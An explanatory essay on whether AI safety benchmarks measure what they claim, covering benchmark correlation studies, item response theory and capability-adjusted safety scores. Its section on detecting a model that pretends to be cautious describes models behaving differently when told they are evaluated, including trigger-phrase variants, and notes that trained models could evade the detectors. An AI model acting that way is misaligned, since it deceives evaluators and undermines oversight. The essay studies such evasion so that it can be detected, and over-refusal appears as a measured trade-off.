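Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of personality and intelligence. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both. They treated every test as a combination of a trait (what it is meant to measure) and a method (how it measures it). Two tests can agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. To tell which, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in a matrix.

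This invented matrix has two traits and two methods:

| | Truthfulness, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Truthfulness, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.60 | | |
| Truthfulness, AI judge | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| Refusal, AI judge | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Here the figures are 0.35 for truthfulness and 0.30 for refusal, which is modest.
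2. These correlations should be higher than those between tests with neither trait nor method in common. They are, since those are 0.10 and 0.15.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They are not, since those are 0.60 and 0.55.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Checking this takes at least three traits.

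The third requirement is not met, which means that a model's rank depends more on the type of test than on whether the test is about truthfulness or refusal.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test resembles the problem of safetywashing. In the 1930s, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of mental alertness. Of the six subtests that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, the three social ones correlated on average 0.28 with one another and 0.36 with the three alertness subtests. The social test therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was separate from general mental ability.

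Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original version of the method has no formal significance tests and that its correlations mix real relationships with measurement error. Another weakness is that the line between trait and method can depend on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to refuse is a nuisance to someone who wants to measure good judgment about harm, but it is what a test of over-refusal measures.

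### What 56 benchmarks have in common

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. The models came from 31 families and included open and closed models.

Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks because few if any individual benchmarks have been validated against an accepted standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and found recurring problems in what the benchmarks measured, the tasks they used and how they scored answers. To form the groups, Desai and colleagues looked at what each benchmark's creators said it measured and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. For instance, they put one benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety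 detection." They ended up with four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behavior).

They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, including bAbI, the scores depended heavily on whether models followed the answer format. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

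The average correlation between benchmarks of the same capability concept was 0.29 higher than between benchmarks of the same safety concept. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The difference between the capability and safety averages grew from 0.21 among models released before October 2024 to 0.38 among later ones.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Apart from summarization, tests of different capability concepts agreed as well as tests of the same one. This makes it harder to measure reasoning separately from knowledge, but it supports using a single capability score to correct safety scores.

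Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. This agrees with the 2024 correlations, but the average difference in correlation strength, ignoring sign, was only 0.04. These four groups therefore seem about as closely related to capability as to the rest of safety. The sign still matters for interpreting the result, because more capable models scored worse on privacy and unsafe behavior.

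The scoring of refusals also affects the unsafe-behavior group, which includes WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer on any test with objectively correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions. The model's score therefore doesn't distinguish between dangerous facts it doesn't know and those it declines to share.

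Desai and colleagues used a relabeling test to check whether individual benchmarks fit better in a different group. They subtracted the average strength of a benchmark's correlations with its own group from the average strength of its correlations with a rival group. A positive result means that the benchmark fits better in the rival group. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the model families.

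For accuracy on BBQ, the test about people from different social groups, the result was 0.15 in favor of reasoning over bias (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced or may just reason badly. The accuracy score also includes the version of BBQ in which the text contains the answer, which had behaved like a reading test in the 2024 correlations. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

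A fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection fitted better with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14. Models use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they lose points if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse. By contrast, OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, clearly belonged in its own group, with results against the three capability concepts ranging from −0.62 to −0.52.

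### Agreement that comes from the scoring

Desai and colleagues checked whether real tests have the same format problem as the invented matrix. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, the gender scores from two different tests should agree more closely than the gender and race scores from one test. They found the reverse, by a margin of 0.72.

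They also used regression to predict how well two benchmarks would agree, based on whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The three formats were multiple choice, free answers compared with a reference answer, and free answers graded by an AI judge. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped the formats into just AI-judged and all others, the coefficient for sharing a format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer had a positive effect.

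This second result is weaker than it looks. The regression covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal. All but one of the refusal tests used an AI judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did. Format and concept therefore overlapped almost completely on the safety side, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The one multiple-choice refusal test does support the paper's interpretation, since it grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests, but it is only one test.

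A better design is to combine each benchmark's prompts with the other benchmarks' scoring methods. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) did this with five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies, making 25 combinations of prompts and scoring methods. The study tested 13 open models and generated each response only once, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

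Scorers can disagree widely about the same responses. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% of them unsafe. The first counts almost any answer as unsafe, and the second requires specific harmful details. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

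The ranking comparison excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated the models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle shifted, including one model adapted for finance that moved by as many as nine positions. In only four of ten harm categories, tests of the same harm from different benchmarks agreed better than tests of different harms from the same benchmark. On this comparison, results were relatively good for fraud and adult content but poor for privacy, political campaigning and hate.

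### Capability can create agreement or hide it

Desai and colleagues state that they did not account for the general ability that may drive scores on many benchmarks. This limits what their correlations can show about safety. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with capability and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) with each other. An evaluator could easily mistake that correlation for convergent validity. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) raises the same possibility for tests of persuasion. It cites a large study with human participants in which the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic.

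Capability can also hide agreement between safety benchmarks. If one benchmark has a correlation of +0.8 with capability and another −0.8, capability alone gives them a correlation of −0.64, which could mask something specific to safety that they share. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work could remove the first principal component from each benchmark and then compare what is left. Safety benchmarks agree only weakly in their raw scores, and until someone makes this comparison, we won't know whether the same is true of scores adjusted for capability.

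A more basic objection to expecting agreement is that safety may combine desirable properties that need not go together, such as keeping secrets and refusing to help with fraud. Doctors calculate a newborn's Apgar score by adding up scores for five signs, including pulse and breathing, and the signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats validation across safety benchmarks as an ill-posed problem because they cover different kinds of harm instead of one underlying competence. This is a good defense of disagreement between, say, privacy tests and refusal tests, but a weaker one when two benchmarks claim to measure the same bias and rank the models differently.

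### Item response theory

So far, these comparisons have used one total score per model and benchmark. Item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, or items. It assumes that each model has an underlying level of whatever the test rewards, and that each item has its own characteristics. In the two-parameter version,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates models above and below its difficulty. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it applies to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. Researchers call θ "ability" even when the test rewards refusing.

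Suppose two models have levels of 0 and 1, and two harmful requests both have a difficulty of 0.5. Passing means refusing.

| Request | Discrimination (a) | Model at level 0 refuses | Model at level 1 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| B | 0.4 | 45% | 55% |

For the stricter model on request A, the exponent is −2 × (1 − 0.5), or −1, so the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Request A separates the two models by 46 percentage points and request B by 10. An item's information is a² × P × (1 − P). A model at level 0.5 has an even chance of refusing either request, so for that model A is 25 times as informative as B.

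Researchers can also use the theory to test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues used a simpler version without the discrimination parameter. They held back a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them, first giving each model one level for both benchmarks, then a separate level for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. If separate levels barely improve the predictions, one level is enough to describe a model's performance on both benchmarks.

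For benchmarks that shared a concept, separate levels raised this chance by 0.012 among capability benchmarks and by 0.032 among safety benchmarks. Pairing refusal with over-refusal gave the largest gain, 0.062. Pairing an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark gave a gain of 0.012, the same as for two capability benchmarks, so by this measure the ethics tests look much like further tests of capability.

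### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter version of item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations between benchmarks. The factor analysis included the 134 models with a valid score on every retained item.

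If all eight benchmarks measured one thing called safety, a single factor should account for most of the differences between models. One factor accounted for 47%, two for 69% and three for 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Factor | Benchmark | Intended to measure | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
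| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Automatic text comparison |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
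| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Matching set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard ranged from −0.77 to −0.67. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a high refusal score may show only that a model refuses a lot. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off in their own set of models, with an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal scores.

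The names of the other two factors are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal, yet Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness and AdvBench under contextual harm. The factors may partly reflect the scoring methods listed in the last column of the table. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use AI judges, and only the two on the contextual-harm factor are scored by matching set phrases. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not validated concepts.

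The study also leaves open whether there are two factors or three. One statistical check favored two, as did one criterion in an analysis of all the individual answers. But every analysis rejected a single factor. The study did not include a capability score, so it can't show how the factors relate to capability.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety is mainly one-dimensional, but it measured only whether models refused harmful requests. It tested 61 configurations of 16 models on jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The first factor was more than seven times as large as the second, although on another benchmark the ratio was only 3.3, just above the paper's cutoff of 3. The result suggests that a model that is strict about one kind of harm is usually strict about others, but refusal could still be one of several dimensions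 of safety.

### Detecting a model that pretends to be cautious

A model could also raise its safety score by behaving differently during a test. This is a form of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated it on HarmBench by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every request, some only for the kind of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

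Item response theory can help here because it predicts a pattern of answers as well as a total. Suppose a model refuses half of the requests on a test. Normally, most of these will be requests that other models also refuse. If the model instead refuses many requests that most models answer, and answers many that most refuse, its total looks ordinary but its pattern is improbable. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the pattern is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the threshold for flagging a model so that it would wrongly flag 10% of genuine models.

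The first check caught 90% of the runs with extra caution about one kind of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with extra caution throughout, because a uniformly cautious model has much the same pattern as one that is genuinely stricter. A second check, which compared the model's level with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught between 94% and 97% of each type.

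There were only about 30 runs of each type, and the models were following a simple instruction. A model trained to evade detection could be much harder to catch. The comparison also requires an earlier estimate made before the model began pretending. Correcting for capability offers no protection, because pretended caution raises the safety score without changing the capability score. The adjustment would therefore count the entire increase as a safety-specific gain.

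### Adjusting one overall safety score

These findings are a problem for anyone who averages many safety benchmarks and then corrects the average for capability. Suppose two invented models, Rowan and Spruce, are equally capable. Rowan refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 55% of harmless ones that look harmful. Spruce scores 75% on both. Both models average 75%, and because they are equally capable, any correction for capability leaves them tied. The adjusted score hides the fact that Rowan refuses more requests of both kinds.

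If the evaluator adds a second refusal benchmark with the same results as the first, Rowan's average rises to 82 and Spruce's stays at 75. Neither model has changed, but Rowan appears to have a safety-specific advantage of 7 points. Many refusal benchmarks are available, so an evaluator could easily do this by accident.

Correcting each benchmark separately and then averaging does not solve the problem. If the evaluator uses linear regression with the same models and weights, the result is identical to averaging first and then correcting.

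Choosing a combination of benchmarks just because their scores agree doesn't help either. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the average correlation among that benchmark, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rose from −0.18 to 0.78. The combined score became much more coherent and measured strictness better, but it was a worse guide to which model someone should use because it now rewarded models for refusing harmless requests.

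An overall score can still be useful for a particular decision, as the Apgar score is. A company that runs a public chatbot might decide that one dangerous answer is as bad as twenty needless refusals and weight the benchmarks accordingly. The total would summarize how well each model meets that company's needs, but another company could reasonably choose other weights and rank the models differently.

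Evaluators can better tell whether safety has improved by more than capability predicts if they correct each distinct property, such as refusal, over-refusal or truthfulness, for capability separately and publish each result. Before adding a benchmark, they should also check whether it adds anything the others don't. Otherwise, they could count accuracy on BBQ as a measure of bias when much of what it measures is reasoning.

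## Regression: the score expected at a given capability

An evaluator can correct a safety score for capability by fitting a regression line of safety scores against capability for a set of reference models, then calculating the evaluated model's residual, the difference between its actual score and the score expected at its capability. Much of this method comes from research on image classifiers, where accuracy confounds measurements of robustness much as capability confounds measurements of safety.

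### Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

A classifier is robust if it still recognizes objects when the pictures differ from those in its training data. A more accurate classifier usually does better on such pictures too, so a higher score on them may only reflect higher accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, started from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and added 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. Their main metric compares a classifier's error rate with that of AlexNet, an older network, which scores 100 by definition. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which looks like a clear gain in robustness. But it also made far fewer mistakes on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), so they introduced a second metric that counts only the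 errors the corruption adds. For each kind of corruption, it is

relative corruption error = Σ(Eₛ − E₀) / Σ(Aₛ − A₀),

where Eₛ is the classifier's error rate at severity s, E₀ is its error rate on clean pictures, and Aₛ and A₀ are the same figures for AlexNet.

Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean pictures and 80% of foggy ones wrong, while a newer network gets 24% and 66% wrong. The newer network is better in fog, but fog adds 42 points to its error rate and only 40 to AlexNet's, so its relative error is 42/40, or 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, with relative robustness barely changing from AlexNet to ResNet and, if anything, declining. According to Ren and colleagues, later researchers drifted away from this early metric.

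Subtracting the clean error rate assumes that each extra point of error on clean pictures comes with exactly one extra point on corrupted ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated the relationship instead. They tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test. In their example, one classifier has 80% accuracy on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while another has 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points between them, compared with 5 for the first.

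To find out how large a loss is normal, they fitted a line to 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness and no training data beyond ImageNet. They first converted each accuracy x to log-odds,

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

because the points then lie closer to a straight line. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%. If the line has slope w and intercept b, the expected accuracy on the shifted test is

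β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b),

where expit converts log-odds back into a percentage. The effective robustness of a classifier is its accuracy beyond that expectation:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one.

With invented values of w = 1 and b = −0.5, the classifier that scores 80% on the ordinary test has log-odds of 1.39 there. Its expected log-odds on the shifted test are 0.89, or 71% accuracy, so its actual 75% is 4 points above the line. For the classifier that scores 90%, the expected accuracy is 85%, and its actual 76% is 9 points below the line.

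Effective robustness can rise even as a classifier gets worse. If a training method lowers accuracy on both tests, the expected accuracy falls too, and the classifier may end up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with a simple before-and-after comparison:

relative robustness = acc₂ with the method − acc₂ without it.

Adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from pictures altered to fool them, show why both figures are necessary. On a test that uses the hardest of several nearly identical video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, meaning they did better than expected for classifiers with such low standard accuracy. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so on average they did worse on this test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

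By these standards, most methods for improving robustness did little for unaltered photographs. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it did not always help. One network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data still fell slightly below the line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to more than 350 language models and 16 datasets. Models with training meant to increase robustness again followed the same trend as models without it.

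### The same calculation for safety scores

To apply this to safety, an evaluator replaces ordinary accuracy with the capability score and shifted accuracy with the safety score. Suppose the reference models give the line

S = 50 + 8C,

where S is the expected safety score out of 100 and C is a capability score with 0 as the average. The residual then plays the part of effective robustness.

| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Expected safety score | Residual |
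|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| B | 2 | 64 | 66 | −2 |
| B with a new safety method | 1 | 60 | 58 | +2 |

B scores 12 points higher than A. But the expected score at B's capability is 16 points higher than at A's, so B's residual is 4 points lower. As with Cedar, B is still the safer model to use, despite its lower residual.

The last row corresponds to the adversarially trained classifiers. The new method makes B less capable and lowers its safety score from 64 to 60, but raises its residual from −2 to +2. A developer who published only the residual could present this as a 4-point improvement.

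When capability has little effect on test scores, correcting for it changes them little. A regression line through Sehwag and colleagues' results would be nearly flat, so no plausible correction would remove the large difference they found between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both of which have high preference ratings.

### Which models define the line

Taori and colleagues could fit their line to classifiers that had had no robustness training, so a classifier on the line had the robustness that ordinary training produces. Developers rarely release language models without safety training, and this can change the ranking.

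Suppose each unit of capability alone adds 3 points to a safety score, and developers of more capable models also do more safety work, which adds another 5 points per unit. A line fitted to their released models then has a slope of 8, as in the example above, and B is 2 points below it. If an evaluator could fit the line to versions without safety training, it might be S = 50 + 3C. B's expected score would then be 56 and its residual +8, compared with A's +2. An evaluator would use the line for released models to check whether B's developer did more safety work than is usual for a model that capable, and the line for versions without safety training to check whether the developer did any effective safety work.

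When an evaluator fits the line to the same models it wants to judge, ordinary regression makes their residuals add up to zero, so the average model always appears to have made no safety-specific progress. If better safety training raised every model's score by the same amount, the line would move up and no residual would change. To detect progress across the whole industry, the evaluator has to fit the line to an earlier generation of models and keep it fixed when judging newer ones.

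Even the direction of the slope can depend on the choice of models. When Wang and colleagues expanded their panel, the correlation between capability and safety was +0.54 among six of the added models and +0.01 among the other 13, compared with −0.45 in the original panel. An evaluator using only the original panel would have expected a more capable model to be less safe, while one using only those six added models would have expected it to be safer. These groups are small, so chance may explain much of the difference.

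### Capability score or training compute

An evaluator can also plot scores against training compute, usually on a logarithmic scale so that each tenfold increase is an equal step. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, plots its results this way. Accuracy rises with compute, but honesty does not rise consistently.

Some developers get much more capability than others out of the same amount of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) regressed MMLU-Pro scores, which measure knowledge and reasoning, on log training compute, and found large differences between developers after accounting for compute and release period.

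Predicting safety scores from compute instead of capability would count efficient training as safety. Suppose two developers use the same compute, but one has better training data, so its model reaches a capability score of 2 while the other's reaches 1. Both models lie exactly on the capability line S = 50 + 8C, with safety scores of 66 and 58, so their residuals are zero. If the expected score for their compute is 62, a line based on compute gives the first model a residual of +4 and the second −4.

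Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on websites that try to steer them away from the best purchase for the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Training compute is the same at both settings, so it can't account for any of the 38-point difference. A capability score could account for some of it if the evaluator measured capability at the same reasoning effort as safety.

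A cruder option is to sort models into a few groups and give each group its own average. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which examines how much strategic considerations explain what models do, sorts them into four groups by the length of the tasks they can complete. It then checks the result using the Epoch Capabilities Index without groups. Grouping avoids assuming that the relationship is linear, but it treats the strongest and weakest models in a group as equally capable.

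### Curves, ceilings and extrapolation

Safety scores usually have a maximum, which a straight line can exceed. The line S = 50 + 8C gives an expected score of 106 at a capability of 7, so a model that passed every test case would still have a residual of −6. Using log-odds prevents this, because expit never gives more than 100%. Log-odds also treat improvements near the maximum as larger. Cutting the failure rate from 3% to 1% is a change of 1.12 in log-odds, while cutting it from 40% to 30% is a change of 0.44. The better measure depends on whether the evaluator cares more about the number of failures prevented, which is larger in the second case, or the share of failures removed, which is larger in the first.

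Log-odds don't help when models reach the maximum score, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and the test can no longer separate those models. Wang and colleagues had this problem with a jailbreak test that used a single attack template, on which 11 of the 22 models refused every request. Using three templates separated the models better. After they adjusted for capability, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and safety on AgentHarm was +0.72 with three templates, compared with +0.50 with one. Results on the two tests were therefore still considerably correlated after the adjustment, but the single-template version understated the correlation because so many models had the maximum score.

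The trend can also bend sharply. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A jailbreak test made up of prompts that had worked on one model could produce a similar bend around that model's capability.

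Bends cause the most trouble when the model being evaluated is more capable than all the reference models, as a developer's newest model often is. In *CAVEAT*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were all at the bottom of the scale at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 reached 11.7% and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. A line fitted to the models up to GPT-5 would have been flat, and an evaluator using it would have credited almost all of GPT-5.6-Sol's score to safety work. But with more reasoning, the same model reached 90.0%, which suggests that competence contributed a lot to its score.

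Flat trends can hide growing dangers in the same way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Across 13 models, size explained 45% of the variance in how much alignment worsened. But models with more than 200 billion parameters accounted for most of the relationship, and the smallest models barely changed. A line fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters would have predicted little loss of alignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters and showed the largest effect.

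The slope of a fitted line can vary considerably across the range, as it does in the compute regression on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the slope in log-odds was 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. The coefficient for DeepSeek's models changed from −1.88 to +2.43, so they appeared to do worse or better than their compute would predict depending on which half of the sample was used. When a new model lies beyond the range of the reference models, its residual should be calculated with several plausible curves. If the sign differs between curves, it is unclear from the data whether the model is ahead of expectations.

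### When models have different training data

Fitting a line also assumes that the capability score means the same thing for every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that a comparison of robustness can reverse when this assumption fails. It compares classifiers trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when the comparison controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it controlled for accuracy on a test drawn from YFCC. Each group did relatively badly on the reference test that didn't match its training data, which lowered its expected score on the shifted test.

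Their solution is to control for both reference tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests. The line becomes a plane. They tried this on models trained on ImageNet, on another captioned collection called LAION, or on a mixture of the two. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one reference test explained 21.6% of the variance and two explained 98.2%. Averaged over four shifted tests, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. Their apparent advantage had come from using ImageNet as the only reference test.

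Language models can differ in the same way, because some developers concentrate on agents and others on knowledge. Suppose that among models with equal scores for knowledge and agent skills, the safety score is simply equal to both. Two invented models, Poplar and Quince, are less balanced:

| | Poplar | Quince |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70 | 40 |
| Agent skills | 40 | 70 |
| Safety score | 55 | 55 |
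| Residual, controlling for knowledge | −15 | +15 |
| Residual, controlling for agent skills | +15 | −15 |
| Residual, controlling for both equally | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who uses only a knowledge test would praise Quince, and one who uses only an agent test would praise Poplar. An evaluator who uses both would find that neither model stands out. But fitting the plane requires some reference models that are stronger in one skill than the other, because regression can't separate two skills that always rise together. Shi and colleagues trained extra models on mixtures of their datasets to get enough variety. They also had to know what every model had been trained on, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

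If a developer trains its models on material that resembles the tests in the capability score, their expected safety scores rise, so their residuals fall even though their safety hasn't changed.

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) cites this result but uses ImageNet as its only reference test, because the models it studies clearly differ in robustness when ImageNet is the reference. This is reasonable for finding internal features that accompany the difference. It would be a poor reason in a safety comparison, where the choice of reference test could create the difference that the evaluator then reports.

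### Differences that remain after adjustment

Wang and colleagues adjusted models' safety ranks for capability, then measured how strongly the adjusted ranks depended on the developer, using an effect size that runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It was 0.34 for their measure of misalignment and 0.57 for their measure of jailbreak resistance. When they left out one developer at a time, the effect size stayed between 0.27 and 0.39 for misalignment and between 0.41 and 0.69 for jailbreak resistance, so no single company was responsible for the pattern. Among models from the same developer, greater capability sometimes went with more safety and sometimes with less.

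This is some of the better evidence that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability. But the capability score came from MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning. If the safety results also depend on other skills, some of the remaining difference between developers could be like the difference between Poplar and Quince.

*XL-SafetyBench* reduces this problem by comparing each model with itself in ten languages. Its regression gives every model its own baseline and includes the model's knowledge score in each language. Adding a separate term for each language still improved the prediction of successful attacks, although it explained only another 3.4% of the variance. For example, the models' average knowledge score was slightly higher in Spanish (87.7%) than in German (86.2%), yet attacks succeeded more often in Spanish (48.3%) than in German (43.9%). Knowledge doesn't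 explain that difference, which may come from the test cases rather than the language, because the test cases also varied by country.

### When the correction removes a real improvement

The main conceptual objection to residuals is that capability may be one of the ways in which a model becomes safer. This diagram shows the possible causes, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

```
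developer's resources ───→ safety training ───→ safety score
          │                       │                  ↑
          │                       ↓                  │
          └──────────────→ general capability ───────┘
```

A developer with more money and staff can do more safety training and also build a more capable model. A regression should remove this confounding. But safety training can itself change capability, which can then change the safety score. An evaluator who subtracts the effect of capability also removes this indirect effect of safety training.

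Suppose a safety method directly adds 6 points to a model's safety score. It also raises the model's capability by half a unit, and each unit of capability causes an 8-point gain in safety. The score rises by 6 + 4 = 10 points, but the residual rises by only 6. The method also caused the other 4 points, and users benefit from them just as much. If the method had instead lowered capability by half a unit, the score would have risen by 6 − 4 = 2 points, and the residual would still have risen by 6.

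The shopping agents suggest that competence can also make a model safer without any safety training. GPT-5.6-Sol got better at resisting manipulation just by reasoning for longer. If the regression line fully captured this effect, the model's residual would be the same at low and high effort, even though users would get the best purchase far more often at high effort.

Statisticians have long warned against adjusting for something that the treatment may have changed. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, applies this warning to machine learning. Huang compared image classifiers over 450 training runs and wanted to make the comparisons more precise using early statistics from each run, such as the error partway through training. Two models may differ in these statistics because they learn differently, so adjusting both with one shared regression could erase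 part of the difference between them. Huang therefore adjusts each model using only statistics from its own runs, to narrow the margin of error without changing the reported difference.

Safety evaluators usually can't copy this, because developers release one version of a model, not 50 repeated runs. They have to compare different models, whose capabilities differ for reasons that may also affect safety. Suppose one model reaches a capability score of 1 through careful filtering of its training data, which also directly adds 5 points of safety. Another reaches the same capability score through a safety method that directly adds 6 points. At equal capability, the second model scores only 1 point higher on safety. An evaluator who didn't know about the filtering would conclude that the safety method had almost no effect.

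Defenders of the method can reply that a residual is meant to measure only how much safer a model is than its capability would predict, not its total safety. Taori and colleagues take the same position on robustness. They agree that more accurate classifiers are useful, and want to separate gains in accuracy from gains in robustness only so that researchers can interpret them correctly. On this view, the 4 points that came from greater capability are still a benefit, but the developer could have obtained them with any other method that made the model equally capable.

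That reply works if evaluators publish the safety score alongside the residual and don't call a model with a low residual unsafe. But the residual still doesn't measure everything a safety method caused, because the two examples with half a unit of capability have the same residual gain and very different effects on users. To measure the whole effect, evaluators need the before-and-after difference in the safety score, just as Taori and colleagues needed relative robustness.

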